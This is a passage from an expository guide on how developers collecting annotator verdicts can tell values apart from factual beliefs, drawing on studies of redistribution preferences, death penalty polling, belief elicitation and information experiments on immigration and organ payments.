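To measure factual beliefs, Harrs and Sterba asked people to place themselves on two ten-point scales. One ran from "hard work usually brings a better life" to the view that success is more a matter of luck and connections. The other ran from the view that most people are poor because of laziness and bad decisions to the view that they are poor because of bad luck and an unfair society. Harrs and Sterba also asked about policies such as universal health care, unemployment benefits and redistribution in general, and combined the answers into one score for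 support.

Their predictions come from a formula for the tax rate that a person would choose if the government shared the revenue equally among everyone:

preferred tax rate = (average income − own income) ÷ weight on fairness + tax rate the person thinks fair

The first part of the formula is self-interest, which matters less to someone who puts more weight on fairness. The second part depends on the person's type. An egalitarian thinks a rate of 1 (100%) is fair because it gives everyone the same income, and a libertarian thinks 0 is fair. A meritocrat's fair rate is 1 if luck causes all inequality, and falls as the person gives merit a larger role. The formula leaves out any damage that taxes do to the economy, which was central to Stantcheva's formula.

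Suppose three people each earn 1.2 times the average income and put a weight of 2 on fairness. Self-interest then lowers each person's preferred rate by 0.1, since (1 − 1.2) ÷ 2 = −0.1. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the meritocrat's fair rate equals the share of inequality that comes from luck.

| Type | Preferred rate if 80% of inequality comes from luck | Preferred rate if 20% does |
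|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 90% | 90% |
| Meritocrat | 70% | 10% |
| Libertarian | 0% | 0% |

The libertarian's result would be −10%, but a tax rate can't be less than zero. Only the meritocrat's preferred rate changes with the belief about luck.

### What Harrs and Sterba found

Egalitarians supported redistribution more than libertarians did, by 0.88 standard deviations. If support follows a bell curve within each group, a randomly chosen egalitarian would support redistribution more than a randomly chosen libertarian a little under three-quarters of the time. The gap between the highest and lowest income groups was smaller, at 0.46 standard deviations. The gap between egalitarians and libertarians shrank to 0.53 when the researchers controlled for beliefs about luck and merit, income, and other background characteristics, and to 0.35 when they also controlled for political ideology.

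Beliefs mattered most among meritocrats, for whom each extra point of belief in merit, on the ten-point scale, was associated with 0.24 standard deviations less support for redistribution. The quarter of meritocrats who believed most in luck were as supportive as egalitarians, while the quarter who believed most in merit were at least as opposed as libertarians. If a developer recorded only whether people support redistribution, the data would group egalitarians with meritocrats who think the rich were lucky, even though evidence that the rich had worked hard should sway only the meritocrats.

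The same one-point difference in belief went with only 0.13 standard deviations less support among egalitarians and 0.12 among unclassified people. The formula predicts no effect for egalitarians, so it is only partly right. The belief questions may be one reason for this mismatch, because "laziness" and "an unfair society" are thick terms, like "cruel". An egalitarian could choose "an unfair society" to condemn inequality, without meaning anything about luck. Another possible reason is that some people the researchers counted as egalitarians were meritocrats who chose carelessly.

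Libertarians did not fit the prediction. Their support for redistribution fell by about 0.32 standard deviations for each extra point of belief in merit. This was a larger drop than among meritocrats, but with only 104 libertarians, the difference could be due to chance. Harrs and Sterba suggest that these people may care about luck in society but think a few dollars are too little to justify interfering. They may also accept a single lottery while objecting to lasting advantages such as family background.

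The main results also appeared in surveys of 10,366 people in Sweden, Norway, Germany, Czechia and Belgium, which used hypothetical choices and different policy questions. The relationship between beliefs and policy support was 50–57% weaker among non-meritocrats than among meritocrats, but libertarians were again an exception. As in Stantcheva's survey, these are correlations, and people may have adjusted their beliefs to fit the policies they support.

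The reasoning behind the formula applies beyond taxes. A factual belief can affect a verdict only through a value that makes the fact relevant. An annotator who did not value preventing bullying would have no reason to change their verdict on the phone ban, however convincing the trial. This is why applying one adjustment to everyone gave the wrong verdict for annotator D.

Knowing someone's values without their factual beliefs is also of limited use. Among the American respondents, the types alone explain about 4% of the variation in support for redistribution. Adding beliefs, and letting their effect vary by type, raises this to about 22%.

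### The unclassified third

Some of the people who didn't fit any type probably have moderate views that the definitions leave out. The most common choice among them, made by about 3% of the whole sample, was to move $1 both times. These people treat luck and performance alike, as egalitarians and libertarians do, but want to remove only part of the gap. Others made choices that are harder to interpret, such as the 77 who moved nothing after the lottery but moved money away from the better performer. They may have misread the question or had an unusual reason.

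The meritocrats are also a mixed group. Someone who moves $2 after a lottery and $1.50 after a contest is nearly an egalitarian, but counts as a meritocrat, as does someone who moves nothing after the contest. Meritocrats who distinguished more between luck and merit supported redistribution less, and their views were more closely related to their beliefs.

Harrs and Sterba used computer programs to sort people into as many as 20 groups based on their two choices. The resulting groups predicted policy views hardly any better than the original four, and worse than splitting the meritocrats into four. So the unclassified people don't seem to include another large type that matters for policy. But a developer who dropped them would lose a third of the sample, so it is better to store each person's two amounts and treat the types as a summary.

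The share of each type also varies a lot between studies. Libertarians made up 29% of Americans in the 2020 study, but when Harrs and Sterba applied the same estimation method to each person's first choice, they got 8%. Their sample had too many liberals, and they offered a finer range of amounts, but nobody has shown that these differences explain the gap. A developer should be cautious about using one such experiment to say what share of Americans hold a given value.

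### Leaving the money alone

A spectator who moves no money may think the earnings gap is fair, or may just not want to interfere with other people's pay. Almås and colleagues acknowledge that "libertarian" in their experiment means accepting the earnings as they stand.

Belguise, Huang and Mo (2024) examined this problem in *Non-Meritocrats or Choice-Reluctant Meritocrats?*, with students at elite universities in China and France. Half the students saw a starting split of 12 to 0, and the other half saw 7 to 5. In both cases, the Chinese students left the split unchanged more often than the French students did. A preference for large gaps doesn't explain this, because someone who wanted a large gap would have changed the 7–5 split.

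But a sincere libertarian would also leave both splits alone. Belguise and colleagues reject libertarianism as the explanation because Chinese students reacted as much as French students when the workers had had unequal opportunities. They also found that the reluctance was strongest among students from working-class and farming families, and absent among those whose families had closer ties to private business. They think the reluctance reflects a weaker sense of political agency, meaning that people don't feel it is up to them to decide such matters.

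The Chinese students who did change the split distinguished between luck and merit. But that comparison leaves out everyone who made no change, including any libertarians. The study shows that the standard experiment can't be used to distinguish libertarians from people who are reluctant to choose, so the results don't show that China has few libertarians.

Spectators may interpret even a lottery differently. Tungodden told Science Norway that people in some cultures do not believe in luck at all, because they see a meaning behind every event. A spectator who thinks the winner was meant to win holds a different factual belief about the cause than one who thinks the winner was lucky, even though both heard the same explanation.

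### When the cause is uncertain

In the first round of their survey, Harrs and Sterba gave 745 spectators a third choice, in which either a lottery or performance had caused the gap and they did not know how likely each was. Someone who moves $2 when one of these is the known cause and $0 when the other is should now move an amount in between. If they move the same amount in both cases, they should move that amount again, since not knowing the cause gives them no reason to change it.

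Of the people who fitted one of the three types, 93% behaved consistently in this sense. The test is easy for meritocrats because any amount between their first two choices counts. It is stricter for the other types, and 12% of egalitarians and 28% of libertarians failed it. So some people who left the money alone in both earlier choices moved it when they didn't know the cause, which makes it doubtful that they held a firm principle against redistribution.

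For this third choice, the types did not differ significantly in how likely they thought it was that performance had caused the gap. Their estimates were also unrelated to their views about luck and merit in American society, which suggests that people did not rely on those views when judging the experiment.

### From a few dollars to other questions

People might be generous with a stranger's $4 but judge differently when their own money is at stake, so Harrs and Sterba asked participants how much of a $1.20 lottery prize they would share with another person if they won. About 64% of libertarians would give almost nothing, compared with 12% of meritocrats and 9% of egalitarians. Most egalitarians and meritocrats would give about half. The types still differed when sharing would cost them money, but the amount was tiny compared with a change in taxes.

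The choices also have some lasting connection to political views. Among people who took part twice, about a year and a half apart, a person's type in one round predicted their policy views in the other round almost as well as their type from that other round did. The two types together predicted these views better than either did alone, which suggests that two choices are a noisy measure and that more choices per person would help.

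It is less clear whether a value measured in one area applies in another. *Acceptance of inequality between children* (2025) found that adults in Shanghai accepted twice as much inequality between children as adults in Norway. The adults' choices predicted their views on policies for children. But people accepted less inequality between children than between adults, and more between older children than younger ones. A developer who measured how much inequality people accept between adult workers would therefore overestimate how much they accept between pupils.

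### A proposal for alignment data

The following design is a proposal that none of the studies above tested. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model should hold people responsible for mistakes in work they did with an AI tool. Annotators may disagree because they have different views about responsibility or different beliefs about how often people could have caught the mistakes.

The developer would hire workers to write short reports with an AI tool, after telling them that the tool can make errors and that a third person may decide their bonus. Some workers would lose a $4 bonus to a worker with an error-free report because of an error visible in the text in front of them. Others would lose it because of an error in a source that only the tool could access. Each annotator would then make three real choices about sharing the bonus: one where the worker could have caught the error,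 one where the worker could not, and one where the annotator doesn't know which. For half of the annotators, the bonus would start evenly split, to identify people who keep whatever split they start with.

Next, the developer would ask annotators for the relevant factual belief: "Out of 100 people whose AI tool makes a mistake in their work, how many could have caught it?" Annotators would give a verdict on the original question about the model only after answering this one. The dataset should store each person's three amounts, estimate, and verdict separately.

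If the proposal works, the estimate should predict verdicts better for annotators who gave more to workers who couldn't have caught the error than for annotators who gave the same amount in both cases. If it predicts verdicts equally well for both groups, the bonus choices probably don't measure the value behind the verdicts, and the developer shouldn't use them to interpret those verdicts.

The groups may be small. If the types were as common as in the American survey, 1,000 annotators would include only about 50 who never moved any money, too few to reliably estimate how much beliefs matter to them. The developer must also be able to create the situation without seriously harming anyone, so the design could work for a lost bonus but not for questions about abortion or war.

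## Asking for beliefs and asking whether a different fact would change the answer

Researchers cannot experiment with real executions, so a developer who wants to know why someone supports the death penalty has to ask. Two kinds of survey question can help. A *belief question* asks what the person thinks is true, for example whether the death penalty lowers the murder rate. A *counterfactual question* asks whether the person's verdict would change if a fact were different, for example whether they would still support the death penalty if it did not lower the murder rate. American pollsters have asked both questions for decades, and anyone who looked at only one set of answers would misread public opinion.

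### What each question adds

The phone ban shows what a developer can learn from each question when people answer accurately. In that example, a person approves of the ban if

probability that the ban works > badness of lost freedom ÷ value of preventing bullying

The right-hand side is the person's threshold, the chance of success above which they would accept the ban. It depends only on their values. The threshold is 4 ÷ 10, or 0.4, for A and B, and 0.5 ÷ 10, or 0.05, for C. For D, who cares little about preventing bullying, it is 4 ÷ 2, or 2, so D would reject even a ban certain to work.

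A belief question puts a limit on a person's threshold. A approves and gives the ban a 0.7 chance, so A's threshold is below 0.7. B disapproves and gives it a 0.1 chance, so B's threshold is above 0.1. A and B could therefore have the same values or very different ones.

The counterfactual question narrows the range of possible thresholds. A would disapprove if the chance were only 0.1, and B would approve if it were 0.7, so both of their thresholds lie between 0.1 and 0.7. D would still disapprove at 0.7, so D's threshold is higher than B's, even though they gave the same verdict and estimate.

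A counterfactual question is only informative if the supposed fact counts against the person's verdict, so supporters and opponents need different versions. C already approves of the ban at a chance of 0.1, and nobody who wants to prevent bullying would turn against it because it worked better, so asking C about 0.7 would be pointless. The question for C has to suppose a lower chance, such as 0.02.

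### A dispute that looks factual

In 1974, the psychologists Phoebe Ellsworth and Lee Ross surveyed 500 people in Northern California about the death penalty (*Public Opinion and Capital Punishment*, 1983). They found that 58.8% were in favour, 30.8% were against and the rest were undecided. Among supporters, 93% thought the death penalty deters murder better than life imprisonment does, and 92% of opponents disagreed. A developer with only these answers would probably conclude that the dispute is about a fact and that good research on deterrence could settle it.

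Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, surveyed 3,554 American adults in July 2026. Pew's *Views of administration of capital punishment by age, education, and race* (2026) reports that 50% of the death penalty's supporters and 17% of its opponents said that it deters serious crime. The two sides were much further apart on whether it is morally justified for a crime like murder, with 90% of supporters and 26% of opponents saying that it is. The questions were worded differently in 1974, so the surveys don't show exactly how far the gap in beliefs about deterrence has narrowed. But about half of today's supporters do not say that the death penalty deters crime, so deterrence can hardly be their main reason for supporting it.

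Some of the 26% of opponents who call the death penalty morally justified may oppose it because of what they believe about how courts use it. Only 11% of all opponents thought there were adequate safeguards against executing an innocent person. But only 32% of supporters thought so, which means many people support the death penalty while accepting that it may kill someone innocent. A belief about wrongful executions seems to decide the matter for some people and not for others, and researchers can't tell which people by asking only what they believe.

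### Supposing that the other side is right

In several polls, Gallup asked supporters of the death penalty whether they would still favour it if it did not deter murder. *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (Radelet and Akers, 1996) quotes the 1991 version, which asked them to suppose that new evidence showed the death penalty "does not lower the murder rate". In 1985, 72% of supporters said they would still favour it, compared with 73% in 1986 and 69% in 1991. In 1986 and 1991, most opponents said they would still oppose it if it did deter murder.

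In 1991, 76% of Americans favoured the death penalty, but only 52% said they would if it did not deter. Radelet and Akers conclude from this drop across the whole population that belief in deterrence is a major factor in public support. But the same figures mean that about two-thirds of supporters would still favour the death penalty without deterrence. Ellsworth and Ross had found something similar in California, where people said that learning they were wrong about deterrence would not affect their attitude.

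Both readings use the arithmetic correctly, and which one matters depends on the purpose. Someone predicting a referendum should care that support could fall by 24 points, while for someone recording values, the relevant finding is that most supporters say their verdict does not depend on this fact.

Neither reading takes into account what supporters already believed. Gross (1998), in *American Public Opinion on the Death Penalty*, reports that only 51% of people in the same 1991 poll thought the death penalty was a deterrent. Since 76% supported it, at least 25% supported it without saying that it deters. The question asked these people to suppose something they already believed or at least suspected, so it is no surprise that they didn't change their minds.

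That leaves at most 51% of the population who both supported the death penalty and thought it a deterrent. If people who already doubted deterrence gave the same verdict both times, all 24 points of lost support came from this group. At least 47% of the group would then have withdrawn their support, compared with a third of all supporters. Gallup could have checked the assumption by cross-tabulating the answers. A developer should do this too, and report counterfactual answers separately for people who hold the belief in question.

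A belief can matter to a verdict without being the reason that first comes to mind. Gross reports that only 13% of death penalty supporters in 1991 gave deterrence as a reason, while 50% said "a life for a life". Yet almost a third of supporters would not have kept supporting the death penalty if it had no deterrent effect. Asking people only for their reasons would have made deterrence seem less important than it was.

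### What happened when belief in deterrence fell

Americans later did lose much of their confidence in deterrence, which offers a rough check on what they had told Gallup. In 1986, 61% thought the death penalty was an effective deterrent, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *New Gallup Poll Results*. By May 2006 only 34% did, as Gallup's *Americans Hold Firm to Support for Death Penalty* (2008) reports. Yet support for the death penalty was almost the same in October 2007 (69%) as in 1986 (70%), after rising to a record 80% in 1994, according to Gallup's *Sixty-Nine Percent of Americans Support Death Penalty*. Gross, writing when belief in deterrence had fallen to 45%, saw no obvious relationship between the two trends.

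Later polls can't show whether people were right when they said they would change their minds, because too many other things changed over these years, including the crime rate. In 1986, support fell by 19 points when people were asked to suppose that there was no deterrent effect. Between 1986 and 2006, the share who believed in deterrence fell from 61% to 34%, a drop of 44%. If support had fallen by 44% of those 19 points, it would have dropped by about 8 points, to 62%. The same calculation starting from 1991 gives 68%. Gallup's actual readings were 69% in 2007 and 64% in 2008, so the estimate based on the 1991 answers was quite close and the one based on the 1986 answers was rather less so.

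Since then, support has dropped for some reason other than a loss of belief in deterrence. Gallup found 49% in favour in November 2026, the first reading below half since 1971 (Jones, 2026, *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level*). Belief in deterrence was 35% in 2015 and 39% in 2026, on a question that Pew Research Center (2026) has asked repeatedly. The share of people who call the death penalty morally acceptable fell from 71% in 2006 to 52% (Death Penalty Information Center, 2026, *New Poll Shows More Americans View the Death Penalty as Morally Unacceptable*). That decline could come from a change in values or from other factual beliefs, since the November poll followed a failed execution in Tennessee (Miller, 2026, *American death penalty support lowest in 55 years after botched execution*). Learning that executions go wrong changes people's factual beliefs, but a survey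 with questions only about deterrence would not measure that change.

Pew's 2026 survey found 66% in favour of the death penalty, 17 points more than Gallup found. Much of this difference probably comes from how the two organisations reach people. *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder* (Oliphant and Cerda, 2026) reports that when Pew ran online and telephone surveys at about the same time, support was 9 to 13 points lower by telephone. A developer who takes verdicts from one survey and beliefs from another could easily mistake such a difference for the effect of a belief, so the same people should answer all the questions by the same method.

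### Beliefs that follow from the verdict

The 93% and 92% in the 1974 survey are suspiciously high, because criminologists were arguing about deterrence at the time and most people know little about the research. Ellsworth and Ross found that their respondents generally didn't know the facts about the death penalty and tended to endorse every reason that favoured their side. For example, 82% of supporters but only 3% of opponents agreed that capital punishment was needed to show criminals that "we really mean business". Ellsworth and Ross suspected that the attitude came first, as part of people's self-image, and that they added the reasons afterwards.

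Another question from the survey supports this suspicion. Radelet and Akers report that 46% of respondents thought abolishing the death penalty in a state would have no significant effect on its murder rate, and 32.6% had no idea. That leaves about 21% who thought abolition would make a difference. The 93% of supporters who said that the death penalty deters better than prison make up about 55% of the whole sample, so at least a third of all respondents said this without also saying that abolition would affect the murder rate. Some may have thought the extra deterrence was real but tiny. Others were probably just agreeing with a statement that sounded favourable to their side.

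A developer can look for this by asking about the same belief in different ways. People asked "Does the ban work?" may use their answer to defend their verdict. They have less opportunity to do so when asked "How many threatening messages would pupils send each month with the ban, and how many without it?" A person whose two answers conflict probably has no firm belief on which to base the verdict.

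People may also hold a belief sincerely but have formed it by reading the evidence in a biased way. *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) tested this with 24 Stanford students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't, along with criticisms of both. The students then rated how well each study was done, from −8 to +8. On average, supporters gave the study that found deterrence +1.5 and the other −1.6, while opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3. After reading the same material, supporters said they had become more supportive and opponents more opposed.

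Later researchers confirmed that people prefer studies that agree with them, but not that reading the studies moves the two sides further apart. In a 2014 repeat of the experiment with 118 people online, participants again preferred the study that agreed with them and again said they had moved further apart. But people are poor at judging how their own opinions have changed, and researchers who instead measured opinions before and after the reading did not find the two sides moving apart. The original experiment also had no comparison group. When the 2014 researchers randomly varied which studies people read, supporters and opponents both shifted towards the evidence they had seen.

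This is fairly good news for belief questions. Someone who thinks a study is poor may still learn something from it, and distrusting a surprising study is not always a sign of bias. Beliefs about deterrence seem to depend only partly on people's verdicts. To find out how far a particular belief can move, a developer has to give people the facts.

There is better evidence that values can change beliefs. In *What Dilemma?*, Liu and Ditto (2013) argue that people resolve moral conflicts by adjusting their beliefs about an act's consequences to fit their view of the act itself. They surveyed more than 1,500 people about capital punishment, harsh interrogation, stem cell research and teaching teenagers about condoms. Participants said how wrong each practice was regardless of its consequences, then estimated its harms and benefits. The more wrong they thought it was in itself, the more harm and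 the less benefit they expected. Few people thought a practice was wrong but beneficial, or right but harmful.

This pattern alone doesn't show which came first, since people may have called a practice wrong in itself because they expected it to do harm. *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, by Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, describes an experiment that Liu and Ditto ran to address this. Participants read an essay arguing that capital punishment is either right or wrong in itself. Neither essay mentioned deterrence, wrongful convictions or any other harm or benefit. People who read that it is wrong came to see it as more immoral, and also as less likely to prevent crime and more likely to kill innocent people. Those who read the other essay moved in the opposite direction on all three points.

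So a difference in factual beliefs between two groups can result from a difference in their values. Annotators B and D both give the phone ban a 0.1 chance of working, but D may say so only because D dislikes the ban. A developer who subtracted the effect of beliefs before comparing people's values would also remove part of the difference in values.

*Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* reports three studies in which people treated moral considerations as legitimate grounds for beliefs that the evidence did not support. For instance, someone might feel obliged to believe that an accused friend is innocent. An annotator who reasons this way may answer a belief question with what a decent person should believe. Asking what odds a neutral stranger would give might get closer to what the annotator actually expects, but the annotator could then describe the stranger's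 belief instead of their own.

### Cheering for a side, and paying for accuracy

Survey respondents sometimes give an answer they don't believe because it makes their party look good. Political scientists call this *partisan cheerleading*. Republicans, for example, have been more likely than Democrats to say that the budget deficit rose under President Clinton, though it fell. Some may have been misinformed, while others may have answered that way because they disliked Clinton.

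Pew's 2026 figures suggest that party matters to beliefs about the death penalty even among people who give the same verdict on it. Among supporters, 59% of Republicans and 38% of Democrats said that it deters serious crime, compared with 33% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats among opponents. The pattern is stronger for beliefs about race and sentencing. Among Republican opponents, 61% said that White and Black people are equally likely to be sentenced to death for similar crimes, compared with 32% of Democratic supporters. If people chose this belief mainly to defend their verdict, supporters should have been more likely to hold it than opponents, whatever their party. These figures can't show whether Republicans and Democrats answered differently to show support for their party or because they had learned different things from different news sources.

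Paying for correct answers can help separate the two. Bullock, Gerber, Hill and Huber (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, offered some respondents small payments for correct answers to factual questions about politics, and in some cases for admitting that they didn't know. The payments sharply reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans. Part of the original gap therefore came from unpaid respondents who knew an answer less flattering to their party, or knew that they didn't know, but said something else.

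A developer can also pay for honest probabilities if an event will later show who was right. Suppose a school is about to try the phone ban, and annotators say how likely it is that threatening messages will fall by half. The developer could pay each of them, in dollars:

payment = 1 − (outcome − stated probability)²

The outcome is 1 if messages fall by half and 0 if they don't. An annotator who thinks the chance is 0.4 and says so can expect 0.4 × 0.64 + 0.6 × 0.84 = $0.76. If they say 0 to make the ban look bad, they can expect 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = $0.60. Exaggerating lowers the expected payment by the square of the exaggeration, here 0.4² = $0.16. Honesty therefore earns the most on average, but saying 0 when one believes 0.1 costs only a cent, and an annotator who feels strongly about the ban may be happy to pay that.

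Payment works less well for beliefs about deterrence, because no event will settle the question soon. The nearest thing to an official answer is expert opinion. Radelet and Akers asked 67 current and former presidents of American criminology and law associations, and 84% said that the death penalty does not lower the murder rate. If a developer paid annotators for agreeing with these experts, a death penalty supporter who distrusts criminologists would give their answer for the money, and the developer would record a belief that the supporter doesn't hold. Payment also doesn't undo the effect that Liu and Ditto found, because people whose values have changed what they sincerely expect will give the same estimate whether or not they are paid.

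### Why answers about imagined facts can mislead

A counterfactual question avoids some of these problems, because the source of a belief doesn't matter if the person can set the belief aside. But many people can't easily do so, just as many readers can't accept the stated facts in a scenario. A supporter who hears "suppose new evidence showed that the death penalty does not deter" may assume the evidence must be flawed and answer as before.

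Asking people to suppose one fact also leaves their other factual beliefs unchanged. Gross reports that 19% of death penalty supporters in 1991 wanted to stop murderers from killing again, which an execution does whether or not it deters anyone else. That reason depends partly on what would happen without an execution, and Radelet and Akers point out that people often wrongly believe a murderer who isn't executed will be free after a short sentence. In 1991, support fell from 76% to 53% when Gallup offered life imprisonment without parole as an alternative, almost as large a drop as the one for deterrence. Some people who still supported the death penalty when asked to suppose it didn't deter may have been relying on a false belief about parole. A developer can't add the two drops together to measure how much support depends on facts, because the same people may have changed their answers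 both times.

Others may give the same answer because the verdict is part of their identity. Gross compares being for the death penalty to being a Republican or a Red Sox fan. In a 1994 survey at Berkeley, respondents heard an argument for the death penalty, an argument against it, both or neither before giving their opinion, and support ranged only from 78% to 82% across the four groups. People with such a settled position may hear a counterfactual question as another request to say which side they are on, and having just said "favour", they may not want to look inconsistent.

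People may also call their view a matter of principle only when the facts go against them. In *The Psychological Advantage of Unfalsifiability*, Friesen, Campbell and Kay (2015) showed supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage supposed scientific findings that either agreed or disagreed with their position. People on both sides were more likely to call the issue a matter of moral opinion rather than fact when the findings disagreed with them, and they put more weight on the facts when the findings agreed. A counterfactual question always presents an unwelcome fact, so it may prompt the same response. The 69% of supporters who would still have favoured the death penalty in 1991 may therefore include some who would have said their view rested on deterrence if nobody had challenged it.

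People can also overstate how readily a different fact would change their answer. The wording of a counterfactual question makes it fairly obvious which answer would be reasonable, and a person who wants to seem open-minded can say they would change their mind without ever having to do it. Others may predict their reaction badly. Someone who says they would drop their support for the phone ban if it failed might, after a real failure, decide that the school hadn't enforced it properly.

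A developer can avoid some of these errors. To reduce the pressure to be consistent, it can randomly assign each annotator either the ordinary question or the version with the supposed fact. This shows how much overall approval changes, but not which people would change their answers. If annotators do see both versions and someone's answer stays the same, the developer can ask whether they accepted the premise: "When you answered, did you imagine that the ban really had no effect on messages, or did you think it would still help?" It can also ask annotators to suppose several facts at once, for example that the death penalty does not deter and that every murderer who is not executed will die in prison.

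Asking for a threshold may be more informative, for example "How many murders would each execution have to prevent before you would support the death penalty?" The answer options should include "none, I would support it anyway" and "no number would be enough". In 1975 the economist Isaac Ehrlich estimated that each execution prevented eight murders, though other researchers strongly criticised this figure. An opponent who would accept executions if Ehrlich were right has different values from one who would reject them at any number, but both could answer "still oppose" to a vague question about deterrence. Many people would find it hard to name a threshold, so a developer should offer a few round numbers. None of the polls described above asked for one, so the developer should also try the question on a small group first.

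### Reading the two answers together

The table below applies when two groups of annotators disagree, such as people who approve and people who disapprove of the phone ban. The groups have a belief gap if their estimates of the relevant fact clearly differ. The counterfactual answer is what most people say when they suppose a fact that counts against their verdict. If a large minority answers differently, as a third of death penalty supporters did, the developer should treat that minority as a separate group and use the table row that matches its answers.

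| Belief gap between the groups? | Would the supposed fact change the verdict? | Most likely reading | What else could explain it | How to store the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The groups disagree at least partly because they believe different things | People want to seem open-minded, or their values shaped the beliefs in the first place | As belief-driven, together with each person's estimate |
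| Yes | No | The belief probably follows from the verdict or from loyalty to a side | People doubt the supposed fact, rely on another belief, or claim a principle because the fact is unwelcome | As independent of this fact, but not yet as a value |
| No | Yes | Everyone's verdict depends on the fact, but the groups have different thresholds | The belief question was too vague to detect a gap | As belief-driven, and collect new verdicts if the shared belief turns out to be false |
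| No | No | This fact has little to do with the disagreement | The groups disagree about some other fact that nobody asked about | As a possible value, after asking about other facts |

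## Giving people information and measuring which answers move

People often misjudge how they would react to a fact they have only imagined. If good evidence about the fact exists, a developer can show it to them and see whether their verdicts change. Economists and political scientists call this an *information experiment*. In many of these experiments, people corrected their beliefs but kept their verdicts. Sometimes the researchers had corrected a belief that the verdicts never depended on, so an unchanged verdict does not necessarily express a value.

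### How an information experiment works

Suppose a developer wants to know how far approval of the phone ban depends on expecting it to work, and a good trial has found that such bans often do. The experiment has four steps:

1. All annotators estimate the chance that the ban would work.
2. A random half of them read the result of the trial.
3. Everyone gives a new estimate and a verdict.
4. The developer compares the two halves.

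*Information Experiments* (Haaland, König and colleagues, 2024), a guide to designing such studies, recommends asking participants for estimates both before and after they receive the information. The first estimate shows who had the most to learn, and the second shows whether they took the information in.

Suppose the annotators who read about the trial end up giving the ban a 0.5 chance on average, and 52% of them approve. The others give it a 0.3 chance, and 44% approve. The effect of the belief is then:

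change in approval ÷ change in belief = (52 − 44) ÷ (0.5 − 0.3) = 40

Approval rises by 40 percentage points for each full unit of belief, or 4 points for each extra 0.1. The developer couldn't learn this from the annotators who read nothing. Among them, those who expect the ban to work may approve of it more often, but perhaps only because people who like the ban are more optimistic about it. Random assignment makes the two halves alike, on average, in their values, politics and education, so a clear difference in approval must come from the information.

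A German experiment shows how misleading the correlation can be. Blesse, Lergetporer and colleagues surveyed 3,066 people for *Do People Support Information Campaigns about Inequality?* (2026). Those who doubted that such campaigns change opinions were much less supportive of them, as we would expect if support depended on that belief. The researchers then told a random group that 63% of the results in a review of earlier experiments showed no effect on average support for redistribution. The share who thought "no effect" was the most common outcome rose from 46% to 63%, but support for the campaigns hardly changed. When people explained why an informed public matters, about 40% said that democracy needs it, which is a reason to inform people even if they don't change their minds.

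### What the calculation assumes

Dividing one change by the other works only if the information affects verdicts solely through the belief. Vilfort and Zhang (2023), in *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments*, point out that information can also affect people through their emotions. If the report on the trial included a bullied pupil's story, annotators might approve of the ban out of sympathy, and the calculation would count this as an effect of their belief about whether the ban would work.

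People may also draw conclusions about things the text didn't mention. Someone who learns that immigrants have little effect on local wages may decide that they also cost the government less. Haaland and colleagues advise measuring these related beliefs. In the phone ban experiment, the developer could ask whether annotators now also expect better exam results.

The calculation can also understate how much a belief matters, because it gives most weight to the people whose beliefs change most. Balla-Elliott (2023) notes in *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* that people who care about a fact have often looked it up already, so they learn little from the experiment. Suppose half of the annotators have followed the research on phone bans. Their approval would change by 100 points per unit of belief, but the trial raises their estimates by only 0.1. The other half's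 approval would change by 20 points per unit, and the trial raises their estimates by 0.3.

| | Rise in belief | Effect per unit of belief | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the research | 0.1 | 100 | 10 points |
| Did not follow it | 0.3 | 20 | 6 points |
| Average | 0.2 | 60 | 8 points |

The experiment still gives 8 ÷ 0.2 = 40, although the average effect is 60. Balla-Elliott reanalysed six published studies with a method that corrects for this. The average effect was larger than the usual estimate in five of them, and more than twice as large in two.

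### Correcting beliefs about immigration

Americans greatly overestimate how many immigrants live in their country, and those with more accurate estimates tend to view immigration more favourably. Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019), in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, tested whether overestimating makes people more hostile to immigration. In seven survey experiments over 11 years, they gave randomly chosen groups the correct figure. Sides reports in Good Authority that in one experiment people's estimates fell by 6 percentage points when they only saw the figure, and by 11 when the researchers explicitly corrected their guess. Their views on immigration did not consistently change.

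A single experiment could have given a different impression. In a working paper with the same title, Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2016) measure attitudes on a scale from 1 (increase immigration a lot) to 5 (decrease it a lot). In 2006, people whose guesses the researchers corrected averaged 3.74 and those who only guessed averaged 3.51, so the correction seemed to make people more hostile to immigration. In 2008, people who read the correct figure averaged 3.53 and those who only guessed averaged 3.83, so the figure seemed to make people less hostile. Across two more surveys in 2010, with 1,863 people in all, the effect of the figure was 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero. Correcting people also had no larger effect on those whose guesses were furthest off.

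In *Immigration and Redistribution*, Alesina, Miano and Stantcheva (2023) surveyed 22,506 people in France, Germany, Italy, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some watched a short video giving the true share of immigrants in their country. Those who did not watch it overestimated the share by 17 percentage points on average, and the video reduced this error by about 5 points. It did not increase support for redistribution, and it raised support for immigration by only 0.036 standard deviations. If the video affected support only by correcting the error, and the effect was proportional to the correction, removing the whole error would still raise support for immigration by only about 0.13 standard deviations.

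The order of the questions affected answers more than telling respondents the true number did. Half of the respondents answered questions about immigrants before the questions about redistribution. Among people who saw no video, answering the immigrant questions first lowered the tax rate they wanted for the top 1% by about 2 percentage points, roughly 90% of the gap between left-wing and right-wing respondents. A developer who asks for factual beliefs before verdicts may therefore change the verdicts without giving any information.

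### Facts that did change verdicts

Paying people for their organs is illegal in most countries, and many people object to it on principle. Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2015), in *Sacred Values?*, asked 3,417 Americans about it and told some of them how a regulated system of payments could make more organs available. Support was 52% without the information and 71% with it. So the verdicts of at least 19% of people depended on what they knew, even on an issue where we might expect values to decide the answer. The 29% who didn't support payments even with the information may have a principled objection, but they may also have doubted the benefits or worried about a harm the information didn't address.

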